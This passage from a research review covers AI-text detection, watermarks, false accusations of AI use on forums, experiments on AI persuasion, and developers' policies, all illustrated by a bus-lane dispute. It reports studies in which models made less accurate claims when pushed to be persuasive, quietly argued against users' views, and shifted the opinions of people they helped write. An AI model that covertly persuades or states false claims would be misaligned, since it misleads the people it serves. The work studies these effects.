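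The risk of a false flag also grows with each comment a person posts. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, someone who writes 30 comments without AI has a 26% chance of having at least one flagged. But the errors probably aren't independent. Most people may never be flagged, while a few whose natural style resembles AI text are flagged repeatedly. For those few, a second flagged comment adds little evidence that they used AI, although everyone else will see it as confirmation.

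### How well people can tell

Readers seldom suspect AI unless something prompts them, but some people recognise it well when they look for it. In a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used chatbots for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. People who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can recognise AI text but point out that experts can't read everything that needs checking.

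The five experts judged whole articles and voted together. A single neighbour reading a 60-word comment has much less evidence. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study of young Discord users who had trouble identifying AI text, especially when it was short.

People mostly look for telltale phrasing to spot AI writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions two examples, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Several of these signs in a long article can be strong evidence, but a short comment may contain only one, and many people wrote that way before chatbots did.

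A neighbour has some evidence that software lacks. They may know how the resident usually writes, and they can notice when a reply ignores the question or ask a follow-up. But readers rarely find out whether their guesses were right, so years of reading a forum may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Someone who has accused ten commenters of using AI and received ten denials can still believe that all ten were lying.

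### What a hidden mark can show

The machine-readable marks that EU law requires can be detected without guessing from style. Anthropic's explanation of the mark in Claude's text says that a model often has several suitable next words. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would work, and the model normally chooses between them with a random number. With the mark, a secret key and the few preceding words supply the randomness instead. Readers don't notice the mark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

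A mark is less reliable in a short reply because unmarked text is more likely to match the key by chance. Suppose a reply has ten places where two words would work equally well, and the key determines which one is used. All ten choices in a marked reply will match the key, but so will all ten in about one of every 1,000 unmarked replies. With only five such places, all five would match by chance in one of every 32. If the user edits the longer reply so that only eight of the ten choices match, about one unmarked reply in 18 would match at least as many. Real marks use more choices and looser matches, but short or heavily edited text weakens them for the same reason.

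News reports in August 2026, including Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), said that new Claude models would mark their text, and they now do. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and many older ones, some of which mark text less reliably. The marks apply worldwide. According to Information Age, Google already marks most of its AI text with the method on which Claude's is based. In October, OpenAI announced that it would start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks (Sharma, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, 2026).

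An opponent in the bus lane thread can't currently check for Claude's mark. Anthropic offers its detection tool only to certain organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's tool, with a target false positive rate of 1%, catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words). After a quarter of the words change, it catches 17%. Suppose ChatGPT wrote all 500 AI comments in the earlier example, each 200 tokens long. If nobody had edited them, the tool would catch 400 but also flag 95 human comments, so 19% of its 495 flags would be mistakes. If every user had changed a quarter of the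 words, it would catch only 85, and more than half of its flags would be mistakes. With a stricter target, the tool would raise fewer false alarms but miss even more of the edited comments.

Many replies are shorter than that. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Anthropic has signed, exempts "very short text" from marking and warns that marks may be less reliable in ordinary text than in very long documents. The law firm Freshfields interprets the exemption to cover text under 200 tokens. A 90-word reply is about 120 tokens, so under that interpretation Anthropic wouldn't have to mark it. Anthropic says it marks all text from supported models anyway, but that a very short passage may not contain enough of the signal to detect.

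Watermarks have one clear advantage over ordinary detectors. A human comment can match the secret key only by chance, so a second-language writer's plain style doesn't make a false match more likely. Chance matches also tend to cancel out over longer text, so checking several comments together would help. Ten 90-word replies contain about 1,200 tokens, and from these a platform with access to the tool could learn much more about an account that a program runs overnight than it could about any single reply. Combining comments helps a style-based detector less, because a person who naturally writes like an assistant does so in all ten.

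Even a reliable match shows only that a particular company's model probably processed the text. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If the resident asks Claude to correct only the grammar, Claude may change too few words to leave a detectable mark. If they write the comment in Spanish and Claude translates it, the English version carries a mark because Claude chose the wording, even though all the points came from the resident. If they take an argument about junction capacity from Claude and put it in their own words, the comment has no mark.

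The absence of a mark proves equally little, since another company's assistant may have written the reply, or the text may be too short or too heavily changed for a mark to be detected. So a mark couldn't settle whether the resident's denial was honest. The resident who wrote in Spanish could truthfully say "those are my own arguments" about a marked comment.

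## What happens to people wrongly taken for AI

Readers sometimes accuse people of using AI without running a detector. Jenny Campbell, a deaf woman who writes on Reddit as a hobby, once answered a stranger's question about mental health with about three careful paragraphs, and someone replied that AI had written them. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* found that she had defended herself against the same charge roughly a dozen times over five months. The accusations sometimes turned into harassment. Campbell struggled to communicate as a child and learned to write well partly because she had to. She suspects that her good writing attracts the accusations.

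This is a case of mistaken attribution, which means mistaking a person's own writing for AI writing, or the reverse. The main evidence that Campbell wrote the comments herself is her word, as it is for most people who type straight into a comment box.

Users of Hacker News describe smaller cases in the thread *Have you been falsely accused of AI-generated content?* One had blogged a transcript of a conversation with a non-native speaker, and a Reddit user was convinced that AI had produced the mangled syntax. Another was accused by a fellow engineer during a code review. The two talked it over and agreed on expectations for disclosing AI use, which is easier for colleagues than for strangers in a comment thread.

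### Accusations of "AI slop"

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026), the largest study of accusations of AI use, analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. A language model judged 7,500 sampled accusations, and the researchers classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or policing what belongs in the community.

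The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both platforms. "AI slop" now makes up 94% of those labels. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes AI slop as low-effort, mass-produced and derivative AI content. The rise in insults doesn't show that people faced accusations ten times as often.

Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fakery, such as "astroturf" and "shill" (someone secretly paid to promote something). Those words showed no such rise. They should have spread too if people had just become more distrustful of strangers online, so the change seems specific to AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year in 2025, so the change could still partly be fashion.

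Surprisingly, when accused comments were compared with similar comments that nobody had accused, the measured traits that statistically distinguish AI text from human text didn't predict which comments drew accusations. For example, if AI text tends to have longer words and fewer typos, readers who were good at spotting it would have accused comments with those traits more often. No such pattern appeared, so accusers probably weren't relying much on the measured traits.

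However, the researchers didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't calculate how many accusations were false. Accusers may also have had evidence besides the prose, such as an account posting three long comments within a minute. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations serve to police who seems authentic "without actually screening for AI", which is a stronger claim than their test can support.

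Many accusations are probably false, because AI-written replies seem to be rare. If AI wrote 2% of replies, close to Pangram's figure for Reddit, and readers were ten times as likely to accuse an AI reply as a human one, about five in six accusations would be wrong. At that same 2%, readers would have to be 49 times as likely to accuse an AI reply for half of their accusations to be right.

People also disagree about what AI writing looks like. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in Vermont and collected the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging articles as AI-generated. The students disagreed about whether AI writing is flowery or plain, and whether it contains more mistakes or fewer. They agreed most that AI sounds neutral and has no opinions, whereas the Wikipedia editors suspected text that was opinionated or promotional.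 The researchers think people often suspect AI when a text doesn't suit its setting. If so, a resident's calm, balanced comment in an angry thread about a bus lane may look more suspicious than an angry one.

### "You are a bot" before ChatGPT

People were dismissing their opponents as machines long before AI assistants became common. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled examples to recognise accusations, and it found about nine million.

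Until 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these accusations included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Early targets were often accounts that posted the same greeting repeatedly or sent standard replies to customers. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accused posts were about politics. In a sample of 2,670 pairs of American users, most accusers leaned left and most of the people they accused leaned right, though left-leaning users also often accused each other.

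Assenmacher and colleagues then looked up the accused accounts in Botometer, a tool that scores how automated an account seems. Accounts accused before 2017 had high scores, but those accused later scored much lower on average. In the later years, accounts with many accusers scored barely higher than accounts with few. Botometer makes mistakes, and bots may have become harder to detect, but neither would explain why the accusations turned into insults at the same time.

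Suspicion is sometimes justified, however. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied more than a million checks that people made on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. The typical account they checked was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical Twitter account. Among accounts that at least five people checked on the same day, those that mostly replied to others had the lowest bot scores, so many of them may have been humans who argued a lot. But Twitter later suspended 22.3% of all accounts checked by that many people in a day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. Suspicion that several people form separately is therefore better evidence than the suspicion of one annoyed opponent.

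Accusing someone of using AI can serve the same purpose as the old insult. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange about ghosting (ending contact with someone without explanation). One person says it is never acceptable, the other says some situations are more complicated, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought this reply was dismissing the second person's opinion rather than guessing who wrote it.

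### What suspicion does to a writer's standing

The best experiments on people suspected of using AI are about freelancers. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans profiles of invented freelancers, each with a name, a photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words. People wrote every press release. In half of them, the researchers made three sentences wordier and replaced common words with rarer ones, so that "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Each participant read four profiles and rated how likely it was that AI had written the text, how good the text was and how likely they were to hire the freelancer.

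| Experiment | Participants | How often they suspected AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% |
| Race | 334 | White men 40.2%, Black men 37.2% |
| Nationality | 272 | Men with East Asian names 42.0%, White American men 35.1% |

All of these suspicions were wrong. Men attracted more suspicion than women only when the wording had been made to sound like AI. The gap between White and Black freelancers could easily be due to chance. The gap for East Asian names lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for writing style. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that a writer's name or photo makes readers suspect AI.

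Participants who suspected AI also thought the writing was worse, whoever the freelancer appeared to be. In the nationality experiment, participants' willingness to hire was about 75 out of 100 when they were surest that a person had written the text, and about 40 when they were surest that AI had.

Suspicion may not have caused all of that drop. The researchers measured suspicion but didn't assign it at random, so some participants may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI. Book reviewers sometimes reason this way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found reviews that called two books AI-generated because the writing seemed generic or repetitive, although neither book could contain text from a language model.

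People reading a freelancer's profile, like people reading a comment, judge a stranger from a short text. But Kadoma and colleagues' participants had no argument to win, and nobody was really hiring. The researchers had also told them that the freelancers might have used AI, whereas most people reading a thread about buses aren't thinking about AI, so suspicion is probably less common there. But once an opponent publicly accuses someone of using AI, every onlooker sees the accusation, and the opponent benefits if onlookers believe it. None of these experiments tested the effect of a public accusation.

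### Lost work, worse prose and ignored evidence

Being suspected of using AI can cost a writer a lot of money, even without proof. Jerry Falade, a chemistry doctoral student, had a reported $2.4 million deal for two crime novels until his agents withdrew the first in July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, reports that people who had read the manuscript said it looked like AI, and that Falade called himself "completely innocent". According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages about the book. His agency said that parts of his account had changed and that it could no longer substantiate what he had told it. Nobody has established whether he used AI, so the accusation may be true.

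Passing a test may not clear someone's name either. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes online digital art communities in which artists suspected of using AI have to draw on a public livestream. The test worked best when an artist clearly lacked the skill to make the disputed picture. When the artist was highly skilled, many people still believed that AI had retouched it. People with weaker ties to the community were more likely to be accused and less prepared to negotiate the rules of the test. One artist went to the police about online harassment after taking part. A resident suspected of using AI would have a similar problem, because writing a good comment on camera wouldn't prove that they had written the disputed one.

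Some people change how they write to avoid accusations. Campbell has stopped using em dashes and now adds mistakes on purpose, which she finds "painful". Such changes may not help much. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others didn't. In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who really are hiding AI help can gain the same small advantage.

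Others may stop posting, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. Assenmacher and colleagues left the effects on accused people to future research. Elmas found that 17.1% of checked accounts later disappeared from a sample of tweets, compared with 14.3% of accounts that nobody had checked yet. But the checks were private, so they can't have discouraged the account holders the way a public accusation might.

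False accusations also harm readers, who may dismiss true information. Suppose a real nurse says in the bus lane thread that she saw ambulances stuck behind cars, and an opponent replies "AI slop". A councillor who believes the accusation will ignore a genuine witness. The councillor could check the ambulance service's records if she had linked to them, but has only her word for what she saw. People can dismiss a whole vote in the same way. Elmas notes that in October 2022, Elon Musk blamed a "bot attack" when a Twitter poll was going against his proposed peace settlement for Ukraine.

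### Whether hidden AI use makes people suspect everyone

Undisclosed ghostwriting can harm people who write without AI, which is one argument against it, but only if readers find out and start to doubt everybody. Careless drafts that readers recognise as AI-written, and scandals like the Zurich experiment, probably do much more to spread suspicion than drafts that pass as the user's own writing. Even undetected AI use makes suspicion more reasonable, though, because any given comment is more likely to be AI-written if more people post AI drafts.

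The closest evidence is Cui and colleagues' finding that employers on Freelancer.com seem to have begun giving less weight even to cover letters written without the site's AI tool. But quietly giving a letter less weight is much milder than accusing its writer of using AI.

Doubt may also spread only when people are reminded of AI, since Zhu and Molnar's participants showed it only when somebody mentioned AI. Publicity can raise suspicion even if hidden automation hasn't increased. In Elmas's data, collective suspicion rose most sharply around Musk's public dispute with Twitter about how many bots it had.

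None of these studies tested whether forums with more undisclosed AI drafting see more accusations against people who hadn't used AI. Undisclosed drafts plausibly add to suspicion, but nobody has shown by how much, and one careful user's contribution must be tiny.

The harm from false denials is easier to see. If people who use AI routinely deny it, onlookers have little reason to believe an honest denial. If the resident in request 8 gets away with the false denial, it may not affect anyone else. But if the lie comes out, the next person in the thread who says "I wrote that myself" will be harder to believe.

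### Whether bans reduce false accusations

A strict ban might protect honest writers by removing the AI text that readers confuse with theirs. But it also makes "you used AI" an accusation of rule-breaking, which gives people another way to attack an opponent.

Where AI comments are rare, removing them does little by itself to prevent false accusations. Suppose AI wrote 20 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and readers accuse 1% of the 980 human ones, which makes about ten false accusations. If a ban removes all the AI comments but readers stay just as suspicious, they will still make about ten. To reduce false accusations, the ban has to make readers less suspicious. It could do so if they trust that it works, but if they think people are breaking it, they may look harder for AI comments.

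There is no good evidence on which effect is stronger. Miklian and Katsos found the tenfold rise in insulting labels both on Hacker News, which had always disallowed generated comments, and on Reddit, which lets each community decide. A ban evidently doesn't prevent such insults, but Hacker News might have had more of them without one. The site added its written rule only about three months before the study came out, so the study can't show much about that rule's effect.

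Wikipedia's experience suggests a risk that editors will explain their decisions less as enforcement becomes routine. Morgenstern and colleagues examined 11,882 flags that editors had placed on articles they believed contained AI text. In January and February 2026, between 63% and 78% of flags came with a reason of at least four words. By August and September, only 20% to 26% did, and 30% to 45% gave only a link, often to a noticeboard where editors discuss AI text. A writer who wants to contest a flag needs to know what looked wrong, though the noticeboard may explain that, and experienced editors may need fewer words. The researchers didn't check whether the flags were right, so the shorter reasons don't show that more flags were mistaken.

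A forum could instead restrict the accusations. Hacker News already asks users to email the moderators about suspected astroturfing rather than raise it in the thread, and it could treat suspected AI use the same way. Someone like Campbell would then have to convince one moderator instead of a crowd. But when a suspicion was correct, other readers would keep replying to an AI-written comment until the moderator acted.

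## Whether AI drafting changes who persuades and what users come to believe

AI drafting could change a public argument even if nobody in the thread suspected it. A resident who posts an assistant's replies may win over neighbours they couldn't have persuaded alone, and may also come to believe what the assistant wrote. Experiments support both possibilities, but most of them had people talk directly with a chatbot, which differs somewhat from someone pasting its draft into a thread.

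### How well AI persuades

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 debates with 900 people for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each person argued with another participant or with GPT-4, then a leading model, about a question such as whether students should wear uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random and allowed four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party.

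When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that people moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent. Without the data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

The estimated gain in GPT-4's persuasiveness from the data is 49%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% loss to a 128% gain. The paper originally reported a statistically significant gain because of a calculation error, which Salvi and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026). Other experiments suggest that such data add little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4 messages tailored to a reader's attributes were no more persuasive than generic ones. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, personalised replies did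 hardly better than generic ones. A resident would probably gain little by giving an assistant an opponent's old comments.

Facts seem to persuade people more than personalization does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in all. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Using participants' personal data added less than one point.

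The instruction to supply facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

Newer models are more persuasive than even trained people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against several groups of humans. People rated a British policy proposal, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who might be human or AI, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how far their ratings moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

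| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

The unlimited AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. The researchers conclude that the volume of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. Volume can't explain all of it, because their figures imply that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and still tied with the limited AI.

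People were poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate as when few were.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, most of the persuasion had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

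Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But they also had much more of people's attention, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Asking GPT-4.1 for facts made it less persuasive, so adding more facts isn't a dependable way to win an argument.

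### What carries over to a thread

A pasted AI comment is less persuasive than a private conversation with the AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, people who only read a 200-word AI message shifted their views by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as people who talked with the same model. The effect of a series of replies in a thread probably falls between the two.

The assistant's speed matters less in a thread, where an opponent may reply hours later. The length of its drafts still matters, since a user can paste 300 words as easily as 50. Even short drafts might help an ordinary resident. The AI limited to human length moved people about five points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. But those members of the public were paid participants arguing positions they hadn't chosen, and a resident who has used the bus stop for two years should be more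 persuasive than they were.

If AI drafting does make replies more persuasive, it shifts influence from people who argue well to people who use an assistant. That could help a resident who learned English at forty against a fluent opponent. It would also disadvantage a neighbour who writes every reply unaided because they think the forum expects it.

The biggest difference between the experiments and a public thread is that other people in the thread can reply. In the experiments, people heard one persuader, and no third person pointed out the mistakes. An opponent in the bus lane thread can look up the junction's capacity and post the correct figure for everyone to see. False claims should therefore be less persuasive in a thread than in a private chat, provided that somebody checks them. But checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take about an hour and a quarter, and few opponents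 will do that for a stranger.

The opponent is also the person least likely to change their mind. Salvi and colleagues found that people tended to finish a debate more attached to the side they had argued, except when they faced GPT-4 and it had their personal data. Most of the people a thread persuades are probably onlookers, who haven't committed to a side. Some of them also know the people arguing, whereas the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study were all strangers to their audience. The researchers caution that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already trusts.

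### What drafting does to the user's own views

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one answer. They were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant (Waldron, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023), and were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

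Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and felons' voting rights. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person might type "In my view" and see the assistant finish the sentence with an argument for abolishing the death penalty. People who saw slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale afterward. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

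Even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the assistant's view. Dolan reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) that the suggestions had a larger effect than the same arguments in a fixed list, so seeing arguments while writing seems to have an effect beyond that of just reading them.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions with AI. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed the ideas those suggestions raised. They didn't notice the influence, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

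In Williams-Ceci's experiments, the researchers warned people about the assistant's bias before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped", one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Warnings can work in an open conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read that it was biased against their party. Perhaps people resist more easily when they can see that something is arguing with them, and a suggestion that completes their own sentence may not feel like an argument.

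Researchers slanted these writing assistants on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary assistants push users in any direction. The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 people used a general-purpose chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Those users' views shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36.

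The hidden campaign failed largely because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the users in that group never saw basic income mentioned. This is less reassuring for drafting, because a resident who asks for a reply about the bus lane has already raised the subject. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favorably to some of them than to others. The more favorable version shifted people's views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This result is probably a better guide to how much a slanted assistant could influence someone who asks it for help with an argument.

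In request 3, however, the slant comes from the resident, who asks for the strongest answer to an opponent. The draft therefore supports what they already think, and will probably make them more certain rather than change their mind. People in Salvi and colleagues' debates drifted towards positions they had been assigned to defend. Posting an assistant's arguments for a position may have the same effect, though the debaters, unlike the resident, wrote their own arguments.

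This complicates adoption, because reading a draft may be part of why a user agrees with it. People also change their minds after reading newspapers, and their opinions are still considered their own, but a user who can't tell which ideas came from the draft can't easily discount them. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the initial idea is his. The notes in request 2 serve the same purpose.

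Notes help only if people use them. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions, given as a rating, bullet points or a full paragraph. An assistant turned each response into a new paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly very slightly. Some may have been happy with the draft, and paid participants have less reason to be careful than people posting under their own names. But the rate was low even when the assistant had only a number between 0 and 100 to work from.

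### When AI rewording improves a discussion

An assistant can also make an argument less unpleasant. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In some pairs, one person occasionally saw three AI rewordings of a message before sending it. They could send one, edit one or keep their own words. The rewordings improved the tone and people's ratings of the conversation without shifting their views on gun policy.

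This is encouraging because the assistant changed how people made their points without changing the points themselves. A resident who asks an assistant to make an angry reply more polite wants something similar. But the chats were private, and people in a thread often write partly to impress onlookers. Politeness can also hide a resident's fury, which a councillor reading the thread may want to know about.

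In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, people rated AI imitations of answers from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, above the real ones. The guests had spoken without a script, and speech often looks clumsy in print, so the comparison favoured the AI. The authenticity ratings also measure only how authentic the answers seemed. Still, the result suggests that readers would find many AI replies at least as relevant and coherent as what people say under pressure.

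The same participants mostly doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable to public debate, but they supported its use if speakers were open about it. After learning that AI had written some of the answers they had just rated, more than 90% kept their original opinions.

### When many people use the same assistant

A thread could become much more uniform if fifty people in it rely on the same assistant, though one person's polished reply has little effect. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found such an effect on style, and shared arguments could matter more than shared style.

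Suppose eleven residents each say whether the lane will delay ambulances, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. Now suppose all eleven ask the same assistant, which is right 70% of the time, and post its answer. Each resident is now more likely to be right, but the majority is right less often, because the eleven posts repeat one answer instead of combining independent judgments.

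Readers would also trust the thread too much. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, eleven independent residents who all agreed would be right about 99% of the time, so a reader who didn't know about the assistant could reasonably treat the question as settled. An assistant that was right 80% of the time would make the thread more accurate than the residents' own guesses would, but nobody in the thread would disagree when it was wrong.

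In a real dispute, people ask for arguments that suit their own side, so the drafts won't all agree. But if supporters and opponents use the same assistant, they may still argue about the same few things. Both sides could write at length about junction capacity without mentioning the delivery lorry that blocks the road every morning, because the assistant has no information about it. Residents who include such details in their notes would avoid this.

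Long drafts take up onlookers' time as well as the opponent's. Twenty replies would take about 25 minutes to read at the AI's average length and four and a half minutes at the debaters', so some onlookers will give up and judge the dispute by its first few comments.

If both sides use equally persuasive assistants, neither gains much over the other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for. An AI company is unlikely to care about a bus lane, but it might care about a dispute over a new data centre.

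### What would settle the question

None of these experiments shows whether one person's ordinary use of AI drafting makes a public argument better or worse. A forum could test this on its own threads, with its members' consent. It would need to assign whole threads at random, because one member's drafts affect everyone who reads them. In some threads nobody would have an assistant, in others only one side would, and in the rest everyone would.

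The forum should measure more than changes of opinion, since a good argument ought to change some minds. It could test what onlookers know about the bus lane before and after the debate, count the false claims that nobody corrects, and check whether people who write without the assistant stop posting. AI drafting would be harmful if onlookers ended up less informed or if unaided writers left. If onlookers learned more and the same people kept posting, the worry about persuasion would be much weaker, even if the side with the assistant won more support.

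Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers need about 1,600 independent people in each group. Onlookers in the same thread read the same comments, so their answers will be somewhat alike. With 20 onlookers per thread and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group would then need 3,120 onlookers across 156 threads, which is feasible for a big forum but not for one town's residents.

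Members in the threads without assistants might secretly use one anyway, which would make the groups look more alike than they should. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their 2026 experiments to prevent this, and a forum could do the same during the study.

To learn whether drafting changes what users believe, the forum could ask them for their views before they see a draft and again a month later. Half of them, chosen at random, would write notes before seeing the draft. If their views moved less towards the drafts than the other users' views did, an assistant would have good reason to ask "What do you think?" before it writes anything.

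## Rules an assistant could follow, tested on the same requests

An assistant receives the resident's request before anyone in the thread sees a reply, so its developer can decide which drafts it will produce. The large companies publish rules on this, mostly about deception and election campaigns. OpenAI also has a rule on labelling AI text.

### What the makers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their current form on 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as political campaigning and lobbying. The nurse story and the twelve voices clearly break the ban on deceit. An honest reply based on the resident's notes doesn't, but it could still break OpenAI's rules if the resident posts it without a label. Under the company's separate sharing and publication policy, people who post its models' output on social media must make it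 unmistakable that AI generated it.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may get help with a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver, but may not produce individually tailored campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI also forbids fake comments and other astroturfing, and applies all these rules to ordinary users as well as official campaigns.

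The council will decide on the bus lane, so the resident's comments fall outside that definition of campaigning. If the lane were on the ballot, a single reply would probably still be acceptable. Fifty replies a day might count as messaging at scale, even if the resident had carefully adopted every one. But the page doesn't define lobbying, and a resident whom the bus company pays to influence the council might be lobbying even if they disclose the payment.

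OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not content designed to manipulate a particular person or group. In one example, a user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at the neighbour. Request 3 also concerns one particular opponent, but answering his point about the junction doesn't exploit him. It would be different if the resident pasted in the opponent's old posts about losing his job and asked the assistant to use them.

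OpenAI has updated the Model Spec more than once since then, and announced a new edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new edition means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The new edition also includes following relevant social norms as a default, which could give ChatGPT a reason to tell the resident about a forum's rule.

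Honesty rules like these mostly concern the assistant's own statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, prohibits even white lies. But this standard applies to Claude's sincere assertions, so writing persuasively or arguing a side at a user's request doesn't count as lying. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz says his own code of honour makes the same exception for playing devil's advocate or another character.

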